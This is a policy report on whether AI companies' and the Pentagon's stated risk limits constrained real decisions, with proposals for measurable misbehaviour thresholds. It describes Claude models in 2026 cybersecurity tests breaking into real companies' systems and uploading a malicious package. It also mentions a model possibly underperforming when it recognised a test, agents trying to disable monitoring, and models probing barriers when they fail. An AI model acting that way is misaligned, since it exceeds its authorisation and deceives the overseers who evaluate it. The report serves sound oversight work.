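A published limit on AI misbehavior may not affect what its author does. One way to check is to look for decisions that somebody delayed, changed or refused because of the limit. Suppose the school district cancels its buses one snowy morning, and the superintendent cites the limit of one injury in a million trips in a notice to parents. The limit constrained that decision, unless the teachers were on strike and the schools would have closed anyway. If the superintendent instead raised the limit to two in a million the night before and then ran the buses, the superintendent changed the limit to fit the decision.

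This test requires evidence of why people acted, which is harder to get than evidence of what they did. A company that explains its own caution has an interest in looking careful. Court records are more reliable because each side can challenge the other's account and the government has to produce its files. In war, much of the record is secret. A limit can pass the test and still be bad if it delays a useful system for little gain in safety.

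### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic announced on May 22, 2025 that it had put stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, on its new model, Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The safeguards are meant to keep people from getting serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and from stealing the model's weights. Claude Opus 4 was the first Claude model released with them.

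Anthropic's policy required AI Safety Level 3 safeguards even for a model below the capability threshold, unless the company had determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards, but it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 did, so it applied them to Opus 4 as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the safeguards early because it expected its next models to come closer to the threshold.

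The safeguards changed how Anthropic ran the model:

- Separate AI classifiers check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related information.
- Outsiders can earn rewards for finding ways around the classifiers.
- Two people must authorize access to the weights.
- The network restricts how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

The network restriction works because the weights are large. If they took up one terabyte and the network limited outgoing data to 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

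Anthropic cited its policy, added safeguards that required extra computing power, and accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. These actions are good evidence that the threshold constrained the release, but not that it delayed it. Anthropic had prepared in advance, so it apparently never had to choose between its threshold and its launch, which would have been a harder test.

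On May 14, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had also made the security standard easier to meet. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a foreign state's control. Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled engineer who decides to steal the weights. Few companies could reliably stop such a person, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its defenses against insiders. But outsiders can't tell whether Opus 4 would have met the earlier standard. If not, the company changed part of the limit to fit the release.

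The post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of changing its original commitment before the release. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken that commitment, given that it had applied the safeguards only provisionally.

A threshold for automated AI research bore more directly on misbehavior than the weapons safeguards, which mainly concern misuse. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. The threshold and that promise led to more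 analysis, but there is no sign that they delayed the model.

### OpenAI's precaution and the restricted releases of 2026

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's test for "High" capability in biology was whether a model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It classified the agent as High and applied the safeguards its framework required for that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the test. The framework changed the release, as Anthropic's had, but did not prevent it.

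Limiting who can use a model is a stronger measure. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a plan to deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. The company briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. This was a sensible way to release a model that is good at finding security holes, because defenders can use it to repair them before attackers get the same ability. But a court that later described these events did not connect the restriction to any threshold in Anthropic's policy. The company may have judged a general release too dangerous without relying on a threshold.

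The same goes for its pause on general releases in November, which its policy permitted but did not require. Discretion lets a company respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds. But outsiders can't predict when the company will use it, and the company can end the pause as freely as it began it.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The most expensive test of a stated limit was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The armed forces had used Claude since 2024. The rules for the national security version were looser than those for the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

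The Pentagon worked with these restrictions for some time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That fall, officials asked the company to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Hegseth's January 2026 memo then required "any lawful use" language in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

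Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the undersecretary, Emil Michael, that Claude's training and testing did not show it was safe for autonomous combat or surveillance of Americans. Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how serious a mistake could be. In surveillance, Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which this report counts as misbehavior. Anthropic also objected that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, which would be a concern even with a model that never made a mistake.

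The dispute came to a head within two weeks:

- **February 24:** Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He also gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
- **February 26:** Amodei refused. He wrote that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".
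- **February 27:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.
- **March 3:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- **March 4:** Anthropic received the notice. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

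Later that week, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. The company sued on March 9, filing in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two different laws.

### Two laws and two rulings

Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The court's account of the memo includes no estimate of how likely any of this was.

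According to the technical record, Anthropic can't access, alter or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and it can't see what the military asks the model. To change Claude's behavior, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test and approve before use. The government eventually dropped its argument about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

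| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that covers the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | August 27: the designation was unlawful | September 25: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |

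In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. She also found that officials had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had not shown that the company met the legal definition of a risk. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that Lin thought the government's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

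The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case proceeded. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the designation in September, Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

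Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It found the risk real even without a remote switch, because the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. The court also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

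Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deception and does not apply to a supplier that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation.

Henderson's concern suggests a reason for suppliers not to state limits. Every developer shapes its model through training, and safety training includes teaching the model to refuse some requests. If such training can count as manipulation, a company that publishes what its model should not do gives the government evidence for a designation. The majority would presumably answer that the Pentagon acted over a term it considered essential, and that few disagreements with suppliers are that serious.

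The ban also narrowed in practice when government lawyers had to defend it. Hegseth had forbidden contractors to do any business with Anthropic. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the department. Under that designation, they could also use it, with a general license, to write software for a national security system.

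On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a narrower law. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

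### Supplier or user?

Underneath the legal arguments, the two sides disagreed about who decides how reliable an AI system has to be. Manufacturers and users usually divide this kind of decision, as they do with a crane. The manufacturer tests the crane and stamps a maximum load on it, say 10 tons, which both companies can check. The construction company decides what to lift and when, but it can't decide that the crane will hold 15 tons.

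Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but its two restrictions did not set a measurable limit for safe use. Anthropic could have said, for example, that Claude confuses ambulances with armored vehicles once in 200 images, and that Anthropic would support autonomous use when the rate fell below one in 100,000. The Pentagon could then have tested Claude and argued about the figure. Anthropic instead ruled out the whole category of use, which is easier to enforce but gives neither side a way to tell when the restriction should end.

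The Pentagon knew more about what it would lose by waiting. It also had a strong argument for control, because an officer who depends on a model during an attack can't plan around a supplier that might add restrictions later. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. That process would be useless if missiles were minutes away.

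He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it. Still, a supplier's question about a live operation would understandably worry a commander.

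"Any lawful use" solves the problem of control but sets no standard of reliability. The law of war forbids deliberately attacking a school, but it sets no maximum error rate for software that identifies targets. Even if Anthropic had agreed to the clause, Directive 3000.09 would still have required a senior review of most autonomous weapons unless the Pentagon waived the review, so agreement by itself would not have put Claude in charge of a weapon. Just Security points out that the Pentagon has never directly stated whether it fields fully autonomous offensive weapons, so the public can't tell whether Anthropic's restriction blocked any project.

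In January Hegseth told commanders to accept "imperfect alignment", but in March he found the risk from one supplier's restrictions intolerable. These positions are compatible, since a commander can reasonably tolerate occasional errors and still refuse to let a company decide which missions its software will support. But the Pentagon quantified neither risk. It also left no record of considering milder measures, such as a contract term that forbids changes to a model without the government's approval. Trump ordered agencies to secure that kind of protection three months later in NSPM-11.

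Anthropic's restrictions clearly constrained the company, which refused the contract terms even though it estimated in court that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in business. Hegseth's clause also constrained the Pentagon, which gave up a model he had praised and spent months replacing it. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved to other companies' models by September 10, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said the change had gone well and that relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case.

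Anthropic's refusal probably did not make autonomous weapons or surveillance safer. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. If another developer accepts all lawful uses and its model makes the same mistakes as often, the risk to civilians is the same. The refusal may have had an indirect effect through Congress, since the Arms Control Association reports that senators became more interested in regulating military AI as they grew more uneasy about the Pentagon's policy changes. However, the House committee's version of the defense bill is less specific than the Senate's and leaves more to the Pentagon.

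### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Newsweek reported that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, during the phase-out period. In June, The Next Web reported Amodei as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

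These explanations would call for different remedies. If a database still listed the school as a military building, a perfectly accurate AI system could have recommended striking it, and so could a careful officer using the same records. If one record in 500 is out of date, about two of every 1,000 strikes will be based on old information. Requiring someone to check a recent image of every target would help with that problem, whatever software the military used. If officers approved recommendations without examining them, they needed more time or the authority to refuse.

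The number of strikes does not show how carefully people reviewed each one. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 50 reviewers on duty at all times would have had an average of 72 minutes for each target. The inquiry would need to report how many people reviewed targets, how long they took and how often they rejected one.

Several statements about acceptable risk applied to American targeting, including the Pentagon's principle of reliability and the NSM-25 framework's conditions on estimating civilian casualties, which remained in force until June. Directive 3000.09 probably did not require a senior review of the software, because a person made the final choice. Until the inquiry's findings are public, outsiders cannot tell whether officers ignored these rules or followed them and still hit the school.

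No public evidence connects the strike to Hegseth's statement, in his January memo, that moving too slowly was the greater risk. To show a connection, investigators would need to find a check that somebody skipped, or a warning that somebody overruled, because of the memo. Armies also attacked the wrong buildings because of old intelligence long before they had AI.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

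Cybersecurity tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026 are a clearer example of misbehavior. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during these tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests.

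Human error made the incidents possible, but in a September assessment, Anthropic also judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A human security tester who noticed signs of a real company's network would be expected to stop and ask. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

None of the company frameworks described earlier sets a numerical limit on unauthorized break-ins beyond which a developer must stop testing or withdraw a model. Most of their thresholds concern what a model can do, which these tests were meant to measure. The incidents as described also fall far short of the deaths or damage that California's law covers. So the companies could have a serious alignment failure without crossing any numerical limit.

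A useful limit would need to specify what its rate is measured over. Four break-ins in 100,000 test runs is a rate of one in 25,000. But if only 40 of those runs had an accidental connection to the internet, the rate among runs where a break-in was possible is one in ten. A company would want both figures, because the rate over all runs reflects both the model's behavior and the quality of the test setup, while the rate over connected runs shows more about the model.

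Anthropic published its analysis, so other developers can learn from it. The most direct repair is to block outside connections and verify the block before each run, which would prevent the same accident without making the model more cautious. To find out whether later training had fixed the behavior, testers would have to safely isolate a network, give a model in it evidence that a supposed simulation was real, and count how often it stopped.

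### Verdicts

Applying the test to the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board requires a record of which requirement the board waived, for which system, and what risk estimate it had seen. Civil agencies must publish summaries of their waivers, so readers can at least ask those questions about them. The failure repository in the Senate's draft would help only indirectly. If a system failed after the board had waived a testing requirement, investigators could compare the failure record with the waiver record.

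The table below can't show how often organizations obey their limits, because most of these cases became public when a company announced its caution, a dispute reached court or something went badly wrong. People seldom announce that they dropped a plan after reading the rules, or that they ignored the rules without causing an accident.

| Case | Statement that applied | What happened | Did it constrain the decision? |
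|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's threshold for weapons assistance | Anthropic released it with stronger safeguards | Yes, though Anthropic had just narrowed the security standard |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's High threshold for biology | OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research | Anthropic published a sabotage report | Partly: it led to more analysis, with no sign of a delay |
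| Anthropic's refusal, February 2026 | Its ban on two military uses | It rejected the Pentagon's terms | Yes |
| The Pentagon's break with Anthropic, 2026 | The "any lawful use" requirement | The Pentagon replaced Claude | Yes, but the requirement limits suppliers, not errors |
| Mythos, April 2026 | No threshold publicly tied to the restriction | Anthropic limited access | Not shown |
| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | A clause that permits a pause | Anthropic paused general releases | No; the clause left the choice to Anthropic |
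| The Minab strike, 2026 | Rules on testing and human judgment | American forces hit a school | Unknown until the Pentagon releases its findings |
| Cybersecurity tests, 2026 | No numerical limit on break-ins | Models entered real systems | No limit to trigger |
| Barrier Removal Board, 2026 | Its power to waive rules not set by statute | Depends on the board's records | Undetermined |

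## 2024 to 2026: proposals for a limit that can be measured

When AI models broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026, none of the models' developers had published a maximum acceptable rate of break-ins. Researchers had been working on how to write such limits since 2024. Most of their examples concern deliberate misuse, but much of the method also works for misbehavior. Misbehavior is easier to handle in one respect, because an operator can count how often a system is used but not how many criminals want to misuse it.

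### Starting from the harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three things that a company or regulator could limit. The computing power used to train a model is the easiest to measure but the worst guide to harm. The model's capabilities are a better guide. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are unreliable. The paper recommends using a limit on risk to help set the limit on capabilities, then relying mainly on the capability limit for decisions.

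Suppose a company decides that its coding agent may let at most one security hole a year reach customers. The agent does a million tasks a year and leaves a hole in one out of every 10,000, so reviewers have to catch 99 of the 100 holes. If a new model disguises its holes so well that reviewers catch only 90%, ten will reach customers. The company therefore has a reason to set its capability threshold at the ability to get more than 1% of holes past reviewers.

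Without a limit on risk, a company might unknowingly choose thresholds that allow far more danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Even so, Koessler and colleagues did not want a release decision to rest solely on an unreliable estimate. A company that exceeded the limit could instead be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

The scope of a limit matters as much as the number. American regulators of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. A company could allow itself ten times the risk by splitting one hazard into ten categories and giving each the old limit.

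Copying a number from another industry doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They also foresaw that competitor clauses can lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects its rivals to.

### Pairing abilities with safeguards

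*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tied each level of ability to a required level of protection. Stelling and colleagues later used criteria based on this work to score AI companies.

The proposal starts with a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. The company then picks two measures, one of danger, such as a test score, and one of how well its safeguards work. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking challenges called Cybench requires a specified level of security. That level is meant to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

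A company's choice of any two of its risk tolerance, the model's capabilities and the safeguards determines the third. A company that wants a more capable model under the same risk tolerance needs better safeguards, and it must pause development until it can provide them. Campos and colleagues observe that few strong safeguards exist for the most serious risks, so in practice a company mostly has to limit the model's capabilities.

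They also describe the tolerance as a budget. A company with a total tolerance of 1% a year might allot 0.6 percentage points to a model that is very good at programming, leaving 0.4 for everything else. This forces people to compare risks that different teams usually handle separately.

They argue that regulators should, in principle, set the tolerance through a democratic process, as aviation authorities do. Inside the company, a named manager would own each risk, and a chief risk officer with no part in the managers' decisions could challenge them. The Pentagon, by contrast, has put its responsible AI staff and its waiver board under the same undersecretary.

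Staff can do most of this work before the final training run, including the estimates of harm and much of the work on safeguards. After that, they only have to measure the model and look for dangers that nobody predicted. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal for anyone worried about delay. The proposal's weak point is linking a score of 60% to a 1% chance of disaster, which Campos and colleagues concede is still hard to do.

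### Estimating the cost of a cyberattack

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, attempted that step in July 2026. They wanted a common minimum for all developers, so that no company could gain an advantage by choosing a looser threshold. For each kind of cyberattack they calculated:

added harm per year = additional attempts × probability of success × harm per success

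For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, the paper assumes that there would be 80 million attempts a year without AI and that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of those added attempts succeed and each costs the victim $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. Across ten kinds of attack, the added harm totals $67.9 billion a year, on top of the roughly $500 billion that cybercrime already costs. The paper then adjusts this total for who can use the model.

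| Who can use the model | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

The comparison figure is $1 billion, which comes from California's law. To get below it, a company's safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow (1 ÷ 67.9). This standard improves on "adequate safeguards" because an auditor can try to measure how many criminals get through a company's customer checks.

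The inputs are much weaker than the method. Anterola and colleagues state that the attack volumes, success rates and effects of safeguards are their own assumptions. The $500 billion comes from other researchers, whose 90% range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. California's $1 billion refers to a single incident, whereas the estimate is a yearly total of mostly small frauds. The estimate also leaves out how AI helps defenders. If better defenses prevented three-quarters of the harm from the less skilled attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

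Some gaps could make the estimated harm too low. The phishing figure counts only additional attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million attempts from 10% to 12%, criminals would take another $16 billion.

By the same method, public access to an older model that can't complete a network attack would add $49.9 billion a year. If that figure is right, developers had already exceeded the $1 billion reference by a factor of about fifty before Mythos Preview existed. Either the estimate is far too high, $1 billion is the wrong yardstick for a yearly total, or those releases were a serious mistake.

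Perhaps for this reason, they base their proposed minimum threshold on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network rather than on the dollar figures. A model that completes the whole attack within a fixed computing budget would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, while earlier models never did.

With only ten attempts, two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Anterola and colleagues would apply the threshold only when the lower end of that range is above zero, to avoid reacting to one lucky run. But under their formula, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. Requiring a lower end above 1% would fix this, since one success in ten gives a lower end of 0.25% and two give 2.5%.

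A shared threshold would have made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity under its framework, which triggered extra safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the more capable Mythos Preview triggered no equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic restricted the model at its own discretion.

The paper concludes that nobody can yet set a defensible number for biological weapons. No single available test covers the whole process from idea to attack, leaves room for better models to score higher, and is trusted by several organizations, and there have been almost no sophisticated attacks to check an estimate against. For AI that speeds up AI research, the paper proposes a threshold of five times the normal pace of progress for three months, and calculates that Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times.

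An operator who wants to limit misbehavior can use the same formula with better data. The operator can count an agent's tasks from system logs and estimate how often it fails from tests. Only the harm per failure still requires judgment, and it is fairly easy to estimate for a deleted file or a late delivery.

### Eight parts of a usable limit

These proposals and the older limits in aviation and nuclear power suggest what a statement of acceptable misbehavior needs so that people can check and enforce it.

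| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A defined event, such as changing a record without permission | Testers and users count different things |
| A unit of exposure, such as a task or an hour | A rate that suits one office may be far too high for a million users |
| A limit, such as 1 in 10,000 | Each official decides what "acceptable" means |
| A confidence level, such as 95% | Ten lucky tests can pass for proof |
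| Required evidence, such as tests on realistic work | The developer can choose easy tests |
| An acceptance authority who doesn't answer for the delivery date | The person in the greatest hurry signs |
| A consequence of breach, such as switching the system off | Staff record the breach and carry on |
| An expiry date | The limit outlasts the evidence for it |

A fixed period of use and a shutdown rule are useful to officials who want to move fast. A commander can reasonably accept a looser limit for a system that will run for 30 days and be shut down if it fails too often than for one that will stay in service for ten years.

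### How many tests a limit requires

If a system fails at a rate of *p* per trial, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can claim 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* when that chance is 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Limit | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as xAI once set for dishonesty under pressure | 5 |
| 1 in 20, as xAI once set for answering restricted questions | 59 |
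| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion per flight-hour, as in aviation | About 3 billion hours |

A test that allows no failures often rejects systems that meet the limit. A system whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing. Testers can raise that chance to 39% by allowing two failures and roughly doubling the number of trials. They have to choose both numbers beforehand, because otherwise they could keep testing a bad system until it passed by chance.

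If a vendor replaces a model every 30 days, as could happen under the Pentagon's rule on new models, testers running 100,000 trials a day could show a rate below 1 in a million only as the replacement arrives. To finish in three days, they would need a million trials a day. If each trial takes a minute, about 700 copies of the model running around the clock could run that many, which a large organization can afford.

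Judging the results is harder. At two minutes each, reviewing 3 million answers would take a person 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Software can easily check whether an agent deleted the wrong file, but not whether its plan for a river crossing made sense.

Even a very low failure rate can mean many failures when a system is heavily used. GenAI.mil, the platform through which Pentagon staff use commercial AI models, reportedly has 1.5 million daily users. If each person uses it once a day and one use in a million fails, there will be about 1.5 failures a day, or nearly 550 a year. That rate would be excellent for misquoted travel regulations but intolerable for classified files sent to the wrong person.

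Reducing failures to one a year would require a failure rate of about 1 in 550 million. Demonstrating that rate would take some 1.6 billion trials, as many as the platform's users would generate in three years. Testing can therefore support limits on fairly common failures, but officials also need other evidence for the rarest and worst ones.

### A sample tolerance

A hypothetical AI assistant drafts plans for moving military supplies. Two hundred officers give it a total of 1,000 tasks a day, and an officer must approve each plan before anyone acts on it. All the numbers in this sample are illustrative.

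- **Events:** An unauthorized action means that the assistant sends, changes or deletes anything without an officer's approval. A serious planning error means that it gives an officer a plan that breaks a listed safety rule, such as sending a convoy through a known minefield, without a warning.
- **Unit of exposure:** One planning task.
- **Limits:** One unauthorized action in 100,000 tasks, and one serious planning error in 1,000.
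- **Confidence level:** 95% for each limit.
- **Required evidence:** 300,000 simulated tasks with no unauthorized action, and 6,300 plans in which independent reviewers find at most two serious errors. A team outside the program writes the tests, and a fifth of them imitate enemy deception.
- **Acceptance authority:** The general whose units will use the assistant. The program manager may not sign.
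- **Consequence of breach:** After one unauthorized action, staff leave the assistant able to read files but not to change them. After four serious planning errors in any day's 1,000 tasks, they withdraw it. Only the general may restore it, after new tests.
- **Expiry date:** After 90 days, or earlier if the vendor changes the model or officers want to use it for more than 1,000 tasks a day.

An assistant exactly at these limits would give an officer one seriously flawed plan a day and take one unauthorized action every 100 days. An officer who catches nine in ten of the flawed plans would miss one every ten days.

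The general may well decide that this is too many. Tightening the limit on planning errors to 1 in 10,000 would require reviewing 63,000 plans instead of 6,300. At 20 minutes a plan, 30 full-time reviewers could check 6,300 plans in under two weeks but would need more than four months for 63,000. If troops were running short of ammunition because human planners couldn't keep up, the general might accept a limit of 1 in 200, which the same reviewers could check in two days.

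The rule about four errors allows for bad luck. An assistant exactly at the limit would make four or more serious errors on about 2% of days. One with twice that error rate would do so on about one day in seven, so officers would usually discover the problem within a week or two, provided they reported the errors. The rule for unauthorized actions is stricter than the limit because a single one may reveal a fault that will cause more.

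### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but AI tests often are not. If testers create 3 million tasks by changing the names and dates in 3,000 templates, and the model treats every version of a template alike, the tests provide about as much information as 3,000 trials. That supports a limit of 1 in 1,000, not 1 in a million. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same weakness in risk models. Most assume that their inputs are independent, although this is rarely justified. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, any of which might be related.

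Failures in service can also arrive together. A faulty update might cause all of GenAI.mil's 550 failures a year in one morning. Staged fielding reduces this danger. If 1% of users receive an update first, they will use it about 15,000 times a day. A fault that affects 1 task in 1,000 will then appear about 15 times on the first day, while everyone else keeps the old version. Staged fielding works poorly for rare faults, because a month without a failure among that 1% would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 150,000 tasks.

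Some models can tell when people are testing them, which is a more troubling problem. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor in a trial about biological weapons, and Anterola and colleagues note that it may have recognized the trial and underperformed. The trial had so few participants that the result could also be due to chance. If a model is more careful in tests than in actual use, running more tests measures its behavior in tests more precisely, but not its behavior in use.

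Records from real use are the natural check, but people miss some failures. An organization can estimate how many by planting known errors. If staff hide 100 errors in ordinary work and officers report 60 of them, then 12 reports of genuine errors suggest that about 20 occurred. Jackson and colleagues add that public incident records are incomplete, and that software vulnerability databases typically don't indicate whether AI played a part.

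Nobody knows what figure to enter for the harm per failure when the failure is loss of control. Officials can instead limit how often an earlier event happens, as American nuclear regulators do with damage to a reactor core. They could count every attempt by an AI agent to switch off its monitoring, including failed ones. Campos and colleagues would let a company describe a severe outcome in words and put a number only on its probability. With either approach, no one yet has data on how many failed attempts to expect before one succeeds.

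Numbers can also look more certain than they are. The $67.9 billion estimate is given to three digits, yet Anterola and colleagues have two estimates of how often one type of network attack would succeed, 8.4% and 60%, and acknowledge that they cannot reconcile them. Testers can partly allow for such uncertainty with a safety margin. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of seven, they can aim for a rate seven times lower than the limit, but this requires seven times as many trials. Writing "acceptable" instead of a number doesn't remove the uncertainty, and makes it harder for others to see.

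Once a product's release depends on a risk estimate, people will be tempted to adjust the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts to estimate each step of a disaster separately, which makes it harder for any one of them to skew the overall result. Regulators can also make their own estimates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organizations within the company, with access comparable to its own risk staff's. They would report incidents and track figures such as how well people oversee the company's AI agents. This should make cheating harder, although evaluators who need a company's permission to stay may hesitate to embarrass it.

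For the rarest failures, the best evidence often comes from a system's design. If the planning assistant has no way to connect to the network that carries orders, it can't send an order however badly it behaves, and engineers can verify the missing connection in an afternoon. Nuclear weapons designers took a similar approach with parts that break in a safe order. A safety case can combine such facts with test results, and Jackson and colleagues recommend including estimates from risk models as evidence.

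The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if the failures are unrelated. In that case, if the assistant tries to send an order once in 10,000 tasks and a barrier fails once in 10,000 attempts, an order gets out once in 100 million tasks. But a capable model that looks for weak points will tend to try when the barrier is not working, so orders would get out more often than that.

### A ceiling on perplexity

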